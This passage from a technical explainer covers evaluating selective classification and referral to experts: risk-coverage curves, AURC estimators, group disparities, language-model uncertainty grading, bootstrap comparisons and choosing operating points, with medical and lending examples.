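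The harm was concentrated among the pictures with the most confident predictions. When half of the pictures were kept, the three-part score left 34 mistakes and the highest probability left eight. When 90% were kept, they left 286 and 283. Gogulapati suggests that many correct predictions have almost the same high confidence, so a little noise from the distance score is enough to reorder them. The regression was also fitted to predict the chance of a mistake accurately, not to rank the pictures, and including distance slightly lowered the calibration error of its probabilities.

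A weaker score does more harm when labelled data are scarce. Gogulapati looked for thresholds that would guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 5% among the kept pictures. With 1,000 labelled pictures for setting the threshold, the network could keep 84.8% of the test pictures using the highest probability and 80.6% using the three-part score. With 250 labelled pictures, it could still keep 70.8% using the highest probability, but no threshold on the three-part score met the guarantee. These figures come from a single trained network.

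The network's highest probability works well as a referral score when it ranks cases in roughly the right order, even if the values are too high. It fails when training has distorted that order, as it had for EfficientNet-V2-XL before Cattelan and Silva repaired its score. It also fails when it doesn't measure the kind of error that matters, as with the top-20 task and the missed eye disease. In those cases, it would rank cases in the wrong order even if the network's probabilities were perfect.

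For a clinic, the highest probability is a sensible starting point because it needs only one network and no extra computation. A different score should replace it only after doing better on labelled scans from the clinic's own patients, at a referral rate the doctors can handle. This comparison takes little work because all the scores can rank the same predictions and be tested with the same set of labels.

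## What should be plotted when plain accuracy is the wrong measure?

Accuracy counts a missed disease and a false alarm as one mistake each, and when few people are ill, it depends almost entirely on the healthy ones. Suppose a network screens 1,000 people, of whom 50 have a disease, and diagnoses disease when its estimated probability is above 0.5:

| Estimated probability | Diseased people | Healthy people | Diagnosis |
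|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 | 1 | diseased |
| 0.60 | 26 | 29 | diseased |
| 0.20 | 8 | 140 | healthy |
| 0.02 | 12 | 780 | healthy |

The clinic refers the most uncertain cases first, so the 55 people at 0.60 see a doctor before the 148 people at 0.20. Precision is the share of people diagnosed as diseased who really are, and recall is the share of diseased people whom the network detects. (The F1-retention curve used the same two words for acceptable predictions of any class.)

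| People referred | Accuracy on kept cases | Precision | Recall | ROC area | Diseased people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 50% | 60% | 0.83 | 20 |
| 55 | 97.8% | 80% | 17% | 0.69 | 20 |
| 203 | 98.4% | 80% | 25% | 0.62 | 12 |

After 203 referrals, the network's accuracy on the remaining 797 people is 98.4%, yet it misses 12 of the 16 who have the disease. Calling all 797 healthy would give an accuracy of 98.0%.

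Recall on the kept cases falls because most of the diseased people referred are ones the network had already found, not because referral harmed anyone. Doctors now examine 34 of the 50 diseased people, and if they make no mistakes, 76% of the diseased get the right diagnosis, up from 60%. The first 55 referrals are more worrying because they produced most of the gain in accuracy but included no patients whose disease the network had missed. A random 55 would have included about one. A clinic worried about missed disease should therefore also plot the number of missed patients against the referral rate.

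### Precision-reject and recall-reject curves

In *Precision and Recall Reject Curves*, Fischer and Wollstadt (2023) replace accuracy on the vertical axis with precision or recall. They compute both from the kept cases only, as in the table above.

The curves were tested on three classifiers that store one typical example, or prototype, per class and assign each new case to the class of the nearest prototype. For two of them, the certainty score was the distance to the second-nearest prototype minus the distance to the nearest, divided by the sum of the two distances. A case at distances 1 and 3 scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. The third classifier used its highest class probability as the score.

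On artificial data with two equally common classes, all three kinds of curve stayed close to the best possible ones when the classifiers kept at least 80% of cases. The real datasets were less balanced. In one, the task was to classify meat samples as high or low in fat (36% against 64%), and in another, to predict whether 306 patients survived five years after breast cancer surgery (26.5% against 73.5%). Precision tracked accuracy until the classifiers kept less than about 30% of the meat samples or 10% of the patients. Below those levels, precision and recall fell, and accuracy overstated how well the classifiers performed.

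The most medically relevant test used steroid measurements from the urine of 147 patients with adrenal tumours, 45 of them malignant. At high thresholds, accuracy rose while precision and recall fell. When at least 80% of patients were kept, the precision curve still resembled the accuracy curve, but the recall curve had a different shape. A clinic would therefore need the recall curve even at modest referral rates. Fischer and Wollstadt left out F1 curves because they found that precision and recall developed similarly, but that finding fits this dataset poorly.

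These curves are weak evidence where few patients are kept. Each test fold held about 15 tumour patients, so keeping 20% of them leaves three. If none of the three has a malignant tumour, recall is zero divided by zero, and recording it as zero lowers the average curve regardless of how the classifier performs.

### Referral aimed at the ROC area

A lender may care more about ranking applicants by risk than about yes-or-no predictions. In *AUC-based Selective Classification*, Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022) therefore choose which cases to refer to raise the ROC area among the cases that are kept. ROC area is the measure that decreased for the Indian eye scans.

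Referring cases by ordinary confidence can lower it, because the cases with scores nearest 0.5 are referred first. When positives are rare, few cases have such scores, and many of those few are positive. In the screening example, 26 of the first 55 people referred (47%) have the disease, compared with 5% of everyone. Pugnana and Ruggieri suggest that this tendency to reject the minority class explains why the existing methods did badly on unbalanced data.

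The GiveMe dataset contains 37,500 test borrowers, 6.7% of whom got into financial distress. When about a quarter of them were referred based on ordinary confidence, only 2.1% of those kept were distressed. This implies that about 76% of the distressed borrowers were referred, along with 21% of the others. Accuracy on the kept cases rose to 98.0%, but calling every kept borrower safe would have achieved 97.9%.

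The alternative uses each case's contribution to the ROC area, which is the average, over all positives, of the share of negatives that score lower. Referring a positive raises the area if it outscores a smaller share of negatives than average. Referring a negative raises it if a smaller share of positives than average score above it. Pugnana and Ruggieri turn these two conditions into a lower and an upper score, and any case between them, positive or negative, is worth referring. On data like GiveMe, with a ROC area of about 0.86, about 80% of all borrowers fall below the upper score, so the band lies far from the usual cut-off of 0.5.

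Two methods, PlugInAUC and AUCross, estimate the band. PlugInAUC uses labelled data set aside from training. AUCross divides the training data into five parts, scores each part with a classifier trained on the other four, and finds the band from the pooled scores, so the final classifier can learn from all the data. Both methods then place the referral band around the midpoint of the estimated band and set its width to reach the chosen coverage.

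The table compares ordinary confidence with AUCross as the target coverage falls from 99% to 75%:

| Dataset (share positive) | ROC area, ordinary | ROC area, AUCross | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, AUCross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiveMe (6.7%) | 0.861 → 0.738 | 0.868 → 0.904 | 94.2% → 98.0% | 93.8% → 93.9% |
| Credit card default, Taiwan (22.1%) | 0.772 → 0.695 | 0.772 → 0.809 | 81.4% → 87.2% | 81.1% → 80.6% |
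| High income, US census (24.6%) | 0.928 → 0.958 | 0.929 → 0.963 | 87.2% → 95.0% | 87.0% → 90.7% |

Ordinary confidence did nearly as well on the census data, so the problem doesn't arise every time one class is smaller. AUCross failed on one task, recognizing cats among the CIFAR-10 pictures, where it kept 94.5% of cases instead of 75% and its ROC area fell from 0.890 to 0.870. PlugInAUC raised the area from 0.909 to 0.921 on that task, and Pugnana and Ruggieri recommend it for images.

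They also consider their approach fairer because it keeps the share of positives stable. But a lender may want to send most of the distressed borrowers to a person, if that person judges them well. On GiveMe at the 75% target, ordinary confidence left 1.5% of all borrowers with a wrong yes-or-no prediction, while AUCross left 4.6%. AUCross makes more sense if the lender will rank the kept applicants and set its own cut-off later.

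### Scoring the referral decisions

Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, evaluate the decisions to keep or refer. A good decision either keeps a right prediction or refers a wrong one. Alongside accuracy on kept cases, they define two measures:

- classification quality = (right predictions kept + wrong predictions referred) / all cases
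- rejection quality = (wrong ÷ right among referred cases) / (wrong ÷ right among all cases)

Random referral has a rejection quality of about 1, and referring only mistakes makes it infinite. Some of the systems studied, which label every pixel of an aerial image, must repeat a large computation for each referral rate. A full curve is then impractical, but the measures can still describe the few rates tried.

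An accuracy-rejection curve doesn't identify the best referral rate. Classification quality is highest at the best rate if a referral is exactly half as bad as a mistake. For model A from the ten-scan example, it is 0.70 without referral, 0.80 at 10%, 0.70 at 20% and 0.80 at 30%. The rates of 10% and 30% tie because going from one to the other means two more referrals and one fewer mistake. If a referral is less than half as bad as a mistake, 30% is the better choice for the clinic. Condessa and colleagues give a correction for other weightings, and they identify comparisons that hold under any weighting. For example, if two scores refer the same number of cases for the same classifier, the one that keeps more correct predictions is better.

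Neither measure solves the rare-disease problem. In the screening example, the first 55 referrals include 58% of the network's mistakes and only 2.7% of its correct diagnoses. That is a rejection quality of 21, but all of those mistakes were false alarms.

### Calibration plotted against coverage

A doctor who wants to know a patient's risk needs the probabilities on the kept cases to be right. Fisch and colleagues therefore plot calibration error against coverage. At each coverage, they compare the probabilities given for the kept patients with how often the disease occurs among them. A smaller area under the curve is better. They start the curve at 5% coverage because too few cases remain below that.

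Reducing calibration error can require quite different referrals from improving accuracy. Suppose a network's probabilities are right for scans from one machine but 0.2 too low for scans from another. Referring every scan from the second machine removes the calibration error. Referring the least confident predictions can't do this if the network's probabilities cover the same range for both machines. The network should also keep a patient whose risk it correctly states as 50%, although a clinic aiming for accuracy would refer that patient first.

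Fisch and colleagues trained a small network to choose the cases, using the original model's confidence and several measures of how unusual each input was. To prepare it for distribution shift, they trained it on altered photographs or on lung scans from a changed mix of hospitals. They then tested it on photographs corrupted in other ways and on 1,337 lung scans from a new hospital. Their method reduced the area under the calibration-error curve by 18–25% compared with standard methods such as selecting by confidence, though the results for lung scans varied more because there were fewer of them.

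A calibration-coverage curve should be plotted with a second curve, because a program that predicts the average risk for every patient would do well on the first. Fisch and colleagues also report the Brier score, which penalizes such a program.

### Groups hidden by the average

Referral can also help one group of patients much more than another. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* tested this on five datasets in which a misleading clue usually accompanies the right answer. One contains chest X-rays, some of which show fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat the fluid with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients with fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

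Average accuracy rose with referral on all five datasets. For the group with the lowest initial accuracy, the results differed:

- On celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognize hair colour, accuracy fell as referral increased.
- On the X-rays, online comments and bird photographs, it rose over some ranges and fell over others.
- On pairs of sentences, where the task was to decide whether one follows from the other, it rose from 65% to 75% with half of all cases referred. The next-worst group went from 77% to 95%.

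On the sentence pairs, referral cut the worst group's error rate by 29% and the next group's by 78%. To show that referral widened such gaps, the paper compares each curve with a group-blind reference. At every threshold, the reference keeps as many right and wrong predictions as the model does, but picks them at random from all the model's right and wrong predictions, so its average curve is identical to the model's. The models did substantially worse than this reference on the worst group, whether confidence came from the highest class probability or from Monte Carlo dropout.

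A group's starting accuracy can determine whether its curve rises or falls. Suppose a group's margins (the model's confidence, negative for wrong predictions) follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the mean is 0.5, accuracy rises from 69% to 82% when the clinic keeps only predictions with a confidence of at least 1. If the mean is −0.25, accuracy falls from 40% to 32% with the same cutoff.

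This suggests improving the weak group's accuracy before relying on referral. In the paper, referral improved results for every group once the models were trained with a method designed to make accuracy similar across groups. That method requires a group label for each training example, which hospitals may not have recorded.

### Language-model answers with fixed labels

Papers from 2026 draw the same curves for language models, with questions in place of patients. Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to evaluate because the right option is known. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models on five sets of 10,000 four-option questions. It compares two ways of ranking the same answers, by the highest option probability and by a score computed from how the model's internal activity changes from layer to layer.

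The new score had a lower AURC in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. The largest gain was for Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, on general-knowledge questions, where AURC fell from 0.505 to 0.287. Gains were small where the option probabilities already ranked answers well. Unlike the option probability, the new score has to be trained on answers already marked right or wrong.

A label such as "not enough information" complicates the curves. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) plots risk against coverage for programs that check scientific claims. Each program splits a claim into conditions, compares each condition with the published evidence, and answers that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. An answer of "insufficient" counts as a prediction and can be right. The program can also abstain when its confidence is low.

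Confidence is the largest gap between support and contradiction for any essential condition. When the evidence doesn't bear on these conditions, support and contradiction are both small, so confidence is low and the program will tend to abstain first on claims it correctly called undecided. The kept claims may then come mostly from the other two classes, as the kept people in the screening example were mostly healthy. Moderate abstention substantially reduced risk on all six models tested, but a curve for each label would show where the improvement came from.

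*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* ranks answers by the confidence that the model states in words. The paper trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require combining several facts, using three different rewards. The results below are for similar questions:

| Training reward | Calibration error | AURC | Accuracy at 10% coverage | Accuracy at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
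| Correct answers | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% |
| Correct answers and calibration | 0.05 | 0.51 | 53.5% | 50.4% |
| Ranking, based on AURC | 0.24 | 0.44 | 66.0% | 57.2% |

The best-calibrated model was not the best at selecting which answers to keep. The three models had similar accuracy at full coverage, so most of the gain came from ranking the answers better. On questions that all three models got right or all three got wrong, the ranking-trained model's average confidence was 0.37 higher for right answers than for wrong ones, compared with 0.06 higher for the calibration-trained model.

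The paper also set thresholds for 75% accuracy on medical examination questions. On 1,273 new questions, the ranking-trained model kept 3.0% (about 38) and got 78.9% of them right, while the calibration-trained model kept 1.4% (about 18) and got 72.2% right. One more correct answer would have brought the calibration-trained model up to its target.

### When a program grades the answers

To grade free-text answers, researchers must decide whether an answer such as "The capital of France is Paris" matches the reference answer "Paris". They usually leave this to a program, and its mistakes affect the curve. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared seven grading methods across eight uncertainty scores, four language models and four sets of questions. Changing only the grading method changed which uncertainty score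 ranked first.

Random grading mistakes are fairly harmless for such comparisons. Suppose half the answers are right and a grader mislabels a random 10% of both right and wrong answers. Two scores with true failure AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 will then appear to have 0.74 and 0.66, which understates both but keeps them in the same order.

The order can change if the grader's mistakes are related to the uncertainty score, often because both depend on answer length. A common uncertainty score multiplies the probabilities of all the words or word pieces in an answer. If each has a probability of 0.9, a one-word answer gets 0.90 and a six-word answer gets 0.53. ROUGE-L, a common grader, measures the overlap between the answer and the reference. If the reference is "Paris", the usual F1 version gives the answer "Paris" a 1, but gives a correct six-word sentence containing it 0.29, below the usual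 cut-off of 0.5. Both measures therefore rate the longer answer lower, even though it is correct.

A made-up case shows how large the effect can be. Of 50 short and 50 long answers, 40 in each group are right, but the grader wrongly fails half of the right long ones. Ranking answers by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.50 for predicting true failures, which is no better than chance, but 0.71 when failures are defined by the grader's labels. Keeping only the short answers raises measured accuracy from 60% to 80%, while true accuracy stays at 80%.

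Santilli and colleagues found this pattern in real data. Answer length competed well with proper uncertainty scores when graders used word overlap or text similarity, but came last when the grader was a language model. They also had four people grade each of 450 answers. Language-model graders agreed best with the human grades, while several older grading methods agreed poorly, partly because the best cut-off varied between tasks.

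They measured failure AUROC rather than drawing rejection curves, but the same problem affects AUGRC. For a fixed set of answers, the two metrics always rank competing uncertainty scores in the same order, even when the labels are wrong.

A language-model grader can introduce its own bias. If the same model grades the answers and supplies the uncertainty score, its mistakes may affect both. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking any such grader against human graders before using it on a new task. Plotting a curve for answer length alone would also help. If length does nearly as well as the proposed score, people should regrade some of the long answers that the automatic grader marked wrong.

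## How sure can one be that one curve beats another?

A curve depends on which cases happened to be in the test set. Another sample of scans from the same clinic would give a different curve, and the two would probably differ most at low coverage, where few cases remain.

### Noise at the confident end

Suppose a network diagnoses 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong. At 5% coverage it keeps 50 scans, so one mistake changes the selective risk by two percentage points, compared with 0.1 points at full coverage. The table gives exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence intervals, which exclude only the true error rates that would make the observed number of mistakes very unlikely.

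| Coverage | Mistakes among kept scans | Selective risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 of 50 | 0% | 0–7.1% |
| 5% | 1 of 50 | 2% | 0.05–10.6% |
| 5% | 3 of 50 | 6% | 1.3–16.5% |
| 100% | 100 of 1,000 | 10% | 8.2–12.0% |

A score that leaves three mistakes among the retained cases looks three times as bad as one that leaves a single mistake, but the confidence intervals for their error rates overlap almost entirely. Even zero mistakes on 50 scans is compatible with a true error rate of 7%. Neighbouring points on the curve also share most of their cases, so one confident mistake raises the curve across many points, which can look like a pattern.

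AURC does not average this noise away, because it gives the most weight to the confident end. If the network ranked its scans at random, its error rate and its AURC would both have an expected value of 0.10, but the standard error would be 0.0095 for the error rate and √2 times as large, 0.0134, for AURC. As a percentage of the expected value, the standard error would be 9.5% for the error rate, 11% for AUGRC and 13% for AURC.

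### What AURC on a test set estimates

Zhou and colleagues distinguish the AURC of a test set from the population AURC, which is the value for all the cases the model could receive. Each case's confidence serves as a threshold, and the selective risk at that threshold is the risk among all cases at least as confident. The population AURC is the average of this selective risk over randomly drawn cases.

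The large-sample weights given earlier follow from this definition. Let G be the share of all cases that are no more confident than a given case. A threshold that refers a share t keeps 1 − t of the cases, so each kept case counts for 1/(1 − t) in the selective risk. Every threshold from t = 0 to t = G keeps the given case, so its total weight is

∫₀ᴳ 1/(1 − t) dt = −ln(1 − G)

On a test set, G is unknown and has to be estimated from the case's rank. Zhou and colleagues compare three ways of doing this for the case at certainty rank k out of n:

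- The harmonic weight, H_n − H_(k−1), gives the usual AURC. It is the average of −ln(1 − G) over the places where the k-th most certain of n random cases could fall.
- The logarithmic weight, −ln(k/(n + 1)), uses the average place instead. It is always slightly smaller.
- The SELE weight, (n + 1 − k)/n, falls in a straight line.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proposed SELE as a substitute for AURC that is easier to optimize, and stated that AURC never exceeds twice SELE. Zhou and colleagues disprove this with five cases of which only the most certain is wrong. Model C from the ten-scan example, with mistakes at ranks 1 and 10, is another counterexample. Its AURC is 0.303, which is more than twice its SELE of 0.110. SELE is a poor estimate of AURC because it measures a different quantity, AUGRC, computed as an average of generalized risks.

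The other two estimators are also biased on small samples. If the test set has only one case, AURC is the loss on that case, so its average over many such test sets is the error rate, however well the model ranks cases. More generally, the estimated weights are too high for uncertain cases and too low for the most certain ones. A small test set therefore tends to make a model with a good ranking look slightly worse than it is.

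The harmonic weights are least accurate for the most certain cases, where they are largest. With 1,000 test cases, the paper's formula gives a typical error of about 0.03 for a case in the middle of the ranking, where the weight is 0.69, and about 1.3 for the most certain case, where the weight is 7.5.

Zhou and colleagues prove that both estimators converge to the population AURC at a rate of √(ln(n)/n). Going from 100 to 10,000 cases cuts the bound on the error by a factor of about seven. The paper's abstract gives the rate as √ln(n)/n, which would make the reduction about 70-fold, but the proof supports only the slower rate.

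They split the test sets of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a collection of Amazon reviews into batches of 8 to 1,024 cases, then compared each estimate on every batch with the AURC of the whole test set. The errors of the harmonic and logarithmic estimates shrank as the batches grew. SELE stayed too low and twice SELE was usually too high, even on large batches. The AURC of the whole test set was itself computed with the harmonic formula, so this test measures how fast the estimates approach a large-sample value but can't be used to detect any bias left in that value.

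They also used the estimates as training objectives. Fine-tuning ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 gave an AURC of 0.050 with the ordinary loss and 0.045 with the harmonic estimate. Training with SELE also gave 0.045, so an objective can be good for lowering AURC even if it estimates AURC poorly.

### Ties, trapezoids and the coverage range

Two programs can report different AURCs for the same predictions. The usual formula averages the selective risks at 1, 2, … n kept cases. Some programs instead join these points with straight lines and add up the trapezoids underneath, from a coverage of 1/n to 1. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, also divide the result by the width of that range. With ten scans, the choice matters a good deal:

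| Method | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the selective risks | 0.153 | 0.085 | 0.303 |
| Logarithmic weights | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.249 |
| Trapezoids | 0.138 | 0.080 | 0.243 |
| Trapezoids divided by width | 0.154 | 0.088 | 0.270 |

Model C changes most because the trapezoidal rule gives only half weight to the first point, where the model's selective risk is 100%. With thousands of cases the differences are usually tiny, but many published methods also differ from each other by tiny amounts.

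Ties can matter more. In the earlier example of a tie between model A's scans at ranks 7 to 10, its AURC is anywhere from 0.141 to 0.191 depending on the order of the file. Averaging over all orders gives 0.166. For AUGRC, Kuboyama gives the averaged weight as a formula. If s cases come before the tie and the tied group ends at rank e, each mistake in the group adds

(2n − s − e) / (2n²)

In the example, s is 6 and e is 10, so each of the two tied mistakes adds 0.02. The mistake at rank 4 adds 0.065, which brings the AUGRC to 0.105.

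Which score wins can depend on the range of coverages. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026) reproduces an earlier study of language models that solve mathematics problems step by step. After each step, Cochran has the model finish the solution five times and computes the entropy of the five answers. One reliability score is "yes" if this entropy never rises from one step to the next and "no" otherwise. A simpler score is the entropy after the last step.

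The earlier study reported that the flag had the better AURC but didn't state the range of coverages. Cochran therefore computed the area over the full range and again up to 73.7% coverage, the share of problems that passed the flag in the earlier study. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of school mathematics problems, the simple entropy had the lower, and so better, area over the full range, at 0.126 compared with 0.131 for the flag. Up to 73.7% coverage, the flag was better, at 0.110 compared with 0.119. Cochran averaged each area over 50 random orders because the flag has only two values, which leaves almost every case tied with many others.

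Comparing curves over a restricted range of coverages is reasonable if the range matches the intended use. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) compared three uncertainty scores on 14 combinations of model and dataset, with the predictions held fixed. Entropy had the lowest area under the curve in 11 combinations for coverages from 50% to 100%, and in nine for coverages from 90% to 100%. Researchers should choose the range before they see the results.

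### Pooled and per-fold curves

Small medical datasets leave few cases for testing, so researchers often use cross-validation. In the thyroid study, for example, each fifth of the data (a fold) was used to test a model trained on the rest. Researchers can then draw a curve for each fold and average the areas under the curves, or pool all the predictions into one curve.

Albzour and Lam did both with 917 images of single cells from Pap smears, 675 of them abnormal. They compared a network called Swin-Tiny with an ensemble that averages Swin-Tiny's probabilities with those of a second small network.

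| | Swin-Tiny | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| AURC, mean of five folds | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |
| AURC, pooled | 0.0072 | 0.0020 |
| Coverage before the first mistake, pooled | 18.3% | 72.8% |
| Abnormal cells missed | 10 | 14 |

The ensemble's AURC is 52% lower by the per-fold average and 72% lower on the pooled curve. Albzour and Lam attribute such gaps to calibration. They rescaled the confidences separately in each fold, so a confidence of 0.97 may be low for one fold and high for another. When the folds are pooled, a mistake that was among one network's least certain predictions can therefore have a higher confidence than hundreds of correct predictions from the others. A clinic would avoid this problem by using one network with one scale, so the per-fold average is the better guide.

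Sadib and colleagues avoided this distortion when they pooled the thyroid images from their five folds. They first replaced each uncertainty score with its percentile within its own fold. For mutual information, the pooled AURC was 0.04499 and the average over folds was 0.04503.

Even without pooling problems, the coverage before the first mistake is fragile because it depends on the position of a single mistake. Swin-Tiny's 18.3% is about 168 cells. If its first mistake were removed, the figure would rise to the coverage before the next one.

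Albzour and Lam tested the difference in mean AURC with a paired t-test on the five folds, which gave a p-value of 0.028. They advise caution because any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their images, so the five differences are not independent. They put more trust in the fact that the ensemble had the lower AURC in every fold. But even that is not strong evidence, because if the two systems were equally good and the folds were independent, one of them would still have the lower AURC in all five folds one time in 16.

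### A sound comparison of two scores

If two scores rank the same predictions, a paired bootstrap shows how much their difference depends on the choice of test cases:

1. Draw n cases at random from the n test cases, with replacement, keeping each case's label and both its scores together.
2. Compute the area for each score on this sample and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
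4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If the data come from several folds, the cases should be drawn separately within each fold.

Pairing matters because a sample with many hard cases raises the area under both curves, and subtracting one area from the other removes most of this shared variation. In the thyroid study, the paired bootstrap found a difference in AURC between mutual information and the variance of the five probabilities, even though their separate 95% intervals overlap (0.0395 to 0.0512 and 0.0318 to 0.0408).

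Gogulapati drew 2,000 paired samples from the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. Adding the distance score lowered failure AUROC by 0.042, with an interval of 0.035 to 0.049. Entropy alone beat the highest probability by 0.0003, but that interval included zero, so 10,000 pictures were too few to show which was better.

The bootstrap works badly at very low coverage. If a test set has no mistakes among its most certain cases, hardly any resample will have one either, and the interval for the selective risk will collapse to zero. The exact interval at the start of this section is safer there.

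A bootstrap over cases also doesn't measure how much the results would change if someone trained the network again. It is enough for a clinic choosing a score for a network it already has, but a claim that one training method is better than another needs several training runs of each. Results can vary widely between runs, even when only the random sampling of a language model's answers changes. In the study that Cochran reproduced, the headline result was that accuracy was 21.9 percentage points higher on problems that passed the flag than on the rest. Three further runs with other random seeds gave differences of 8.3, 13.8 and 5.2 points.

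It is best to report the two kinds of variation separately, with an interval over cases for each trained network and the spread of the differences across networks. Repeated splits of the data can't replace repeated training runs. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) reports standard errors from ten overlapping splits and states that they apply only to the fitted model. *CHASE* (2026), which compares ways of abstaining on ambiguous cases, treats ten independent simulator seeds as the units of its tests. If two methods were equally likely to win on each seed, one of them would win on all ten only about once in 500 times.

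Testing many scores, datasets and coverages will produce some differences by luck. *CHASE* corrects for this with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result above 0.05. Albzour and Lam made four comparisons, with p-values of 0.014 for ROC area, 0.028 for AURC, 0.094 for the F1 score and 0.109 for accuracy. Holm's method raises the smallest to 0.056, so none of the four would count as significant. AURC was their main measure, so testing it alone is fair if they chose it before seeing the results.

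Correcting for multiple comparisons loosens the limits on error. One of Gogulapati's thresholds accepted 845 of 1,000 labelled pictures, 15 of them wrong, an error rate of 1.8%. Tested alone, it would have a 95% upper limit on that rate of about 2.7%. Gogulapati had to allow for 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, which raised the limit to 4.0%. Comparing fewer candidates, chosen in advance, gives tighter limits.

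### How many labels settle a comparison?

Finding which model has the better AUGRC takes more labels than finding which is more accurate, because a label can affect the AUGRC comparison even where the models make the same prediction. Suppose two models call the same two scans healthy, but the first is more certain about scan 1 than scan 2, and the second is more certain about scan 2 than scan 1. The second model has the better AUGRC if only scan 1 is diseased, and the first does if only scan 2 is.

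Kuboyama's stopping test gives every unlabelled case the label that would help the rival most. If the leader still wins, no further labels can change the result. In 108 comparisons on nine datasets, the candidates disagreed on about 21% of cases. Labelling those cases always settled which candidate had the better accuracy, but never which had the better AUGRC. To settle AUGRC, even someone who knew all the labels and picked the most useful ones would have needed 56–57% of them on average.

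The confidence rankings alone can show that a labelling budget is too small. When two models make the same predictions, the effect of a case's label on the comparison is proportional to the gap between the case's two ranks. To determine the winner, the labelled cases must account for at least half of the total gap. For a large set ranked in two independent random orders, even the cases with the widest gaps reach half only when a quarter of the set is labelled. In 96 of the 108 comparisons, a calculation of this kind ruled out a budget of 20% before anyone read a label.

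This standard is stricter than most users need. Meeting it requires certainty about which model is ahead on one fixed set of cases, however small its lead, and that model could still do worse on next year's patients. A clinic could label a random sample and use the paired bootstrap, accepting a small risk of choosing the slightly worse model. If it prefers a guarantee, it can stop Kuboyama's method early and get an upper bound on how far the chosen model trails the best one.

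### Wrong labels

The calculations so far assume that the labels are right. Suppose there are two classes and a random share q of the test labels is wrong. Some correct predictions then count as mistakes, and some mistakes count as correct:

measured selective risk = q + (1 − 2q) × true selective risk

The same formula holds for AURC, since it is an average of selective risks. With 2% wrong labels, true AURCs of 0.010 and 0.020 become 0.030 and 0.039 on average, so the better score stays ahead but no longer looks twice as good. Wrong labels distort the curve most at the confident end, where true mistakes are rare. The 50 most certain cases have a 64% chance of including at least one wrong label, so even a perfect score would often appear to rank a mistake among them.

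Wrong labels may matter for the Pap smear result, because experts do not always agree on cytology diagnoses, as Albzour and Lam note. One wrong label could explain why Swin-Tiny's first pooled mistake came at 18.3% coverage.

Systematic labelling errors are harder to allow for than random ones. If the same readers labelled the training and test images, a network may learn their habitual mistakes, and its wrong answers will then match the test labels and count as correct. No amount of extra test data labelled by those readers would reveal this.

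Rabanser and Papernot list cleaner labels among the ways to narrow the gap to the perfect-ranking curve. Confident learning, used in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), flags possible label errors by comparing a model's probability for each class with the average for that class. It misses an error if the probability for the true class is too low, and it can suggest the wrong replacement if another class has a high probability. People therefore still have to check the labels it flags.

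The choice of cases to check can bias the comparison. If researchers re-examine only one model's confident mistakes, every correction that changes a result will favour that model. They should check both models' confident mistakes and a random sample of the predictions counted as right, without knowing which model made each prediction.

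## What is referral to a real expert worth?

A clinic has to choose one threshold, and so one point on the curve. It usually starts from a limit on wrong diagnoses or from the number of scans its doctors can read.

### Reading off an operating point

The lowest referral rate that meets a limit on errors depends on which patients the limit covers. Suppose at most 10% of diagnoses may be wrong. If the limit applies to all patients and the doctors never make mistakes, model A from the ten-scan example needs 30% referral, which leaves one mistake among ten patients. If it applies only to patients diagnosed by the model, model A needs 70% referral. Until then, the mistake at rank 4 stays among the kept scans. It makes up 14% of them at 30% referral and 25% at 60%, because the scans referred in between were diagnosed correctly.

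A clinic that can refer only a limited share of its scans should also check accuracy at lower referral rates. With model A, overall accuracy is 80% when doctors read 20% of the scans, but it is also 80% when they read 10%, so they could read half as many scans with the same accuracy.

An operating point chosen because it looked good on the test set will probably do worse in use. In the Pap smear study, Albzour and Lam's ensemble made no mistakes on the 72.8% of cells it was most certain about, or about 668 cells. If that coverage had been fixed in advance, zero mistakes would put a 95% upper limit of about 0.45% on the true error rate. But the coverage was chosen to end just before the first mistake, which guarantees a count of zero, so that limit is too low.

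### Three ways to state the goal

Researchers formalize the choice of threshold in three ways:

- The cost-based model sets a price for a referral and a price for each mistake, and minimizes the expected total.
- The bounded-improvement model sets a maximum selective risk and keeps as many cases as possible.
- The bounded-abstention model sets a minimum coverage and makes the selective risk as low as possible.

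*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proved that all three models have solutions of the same form, and calls the third the bounded-coverage model. The classifier gives each case the prediction with the lowest expected loss. The system keeps the case if that loss is below a threshold and refers it if it is above. Cases exactly at the threshold may need to be decided at random. This selection rule is also optimal for a classifier that makes worse predictions, so a hospital can apply it to a network it already owns.

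Suppose a clinic has 100 scans. The model has a 2% chance of misdiagnosing each of the first 50 and a 10% chance of misdiagnosing each of the other 50.

| Goal | Scans kept | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-based: a referral costs 5% as much as a mistake | the 50 safer ones | 2% |
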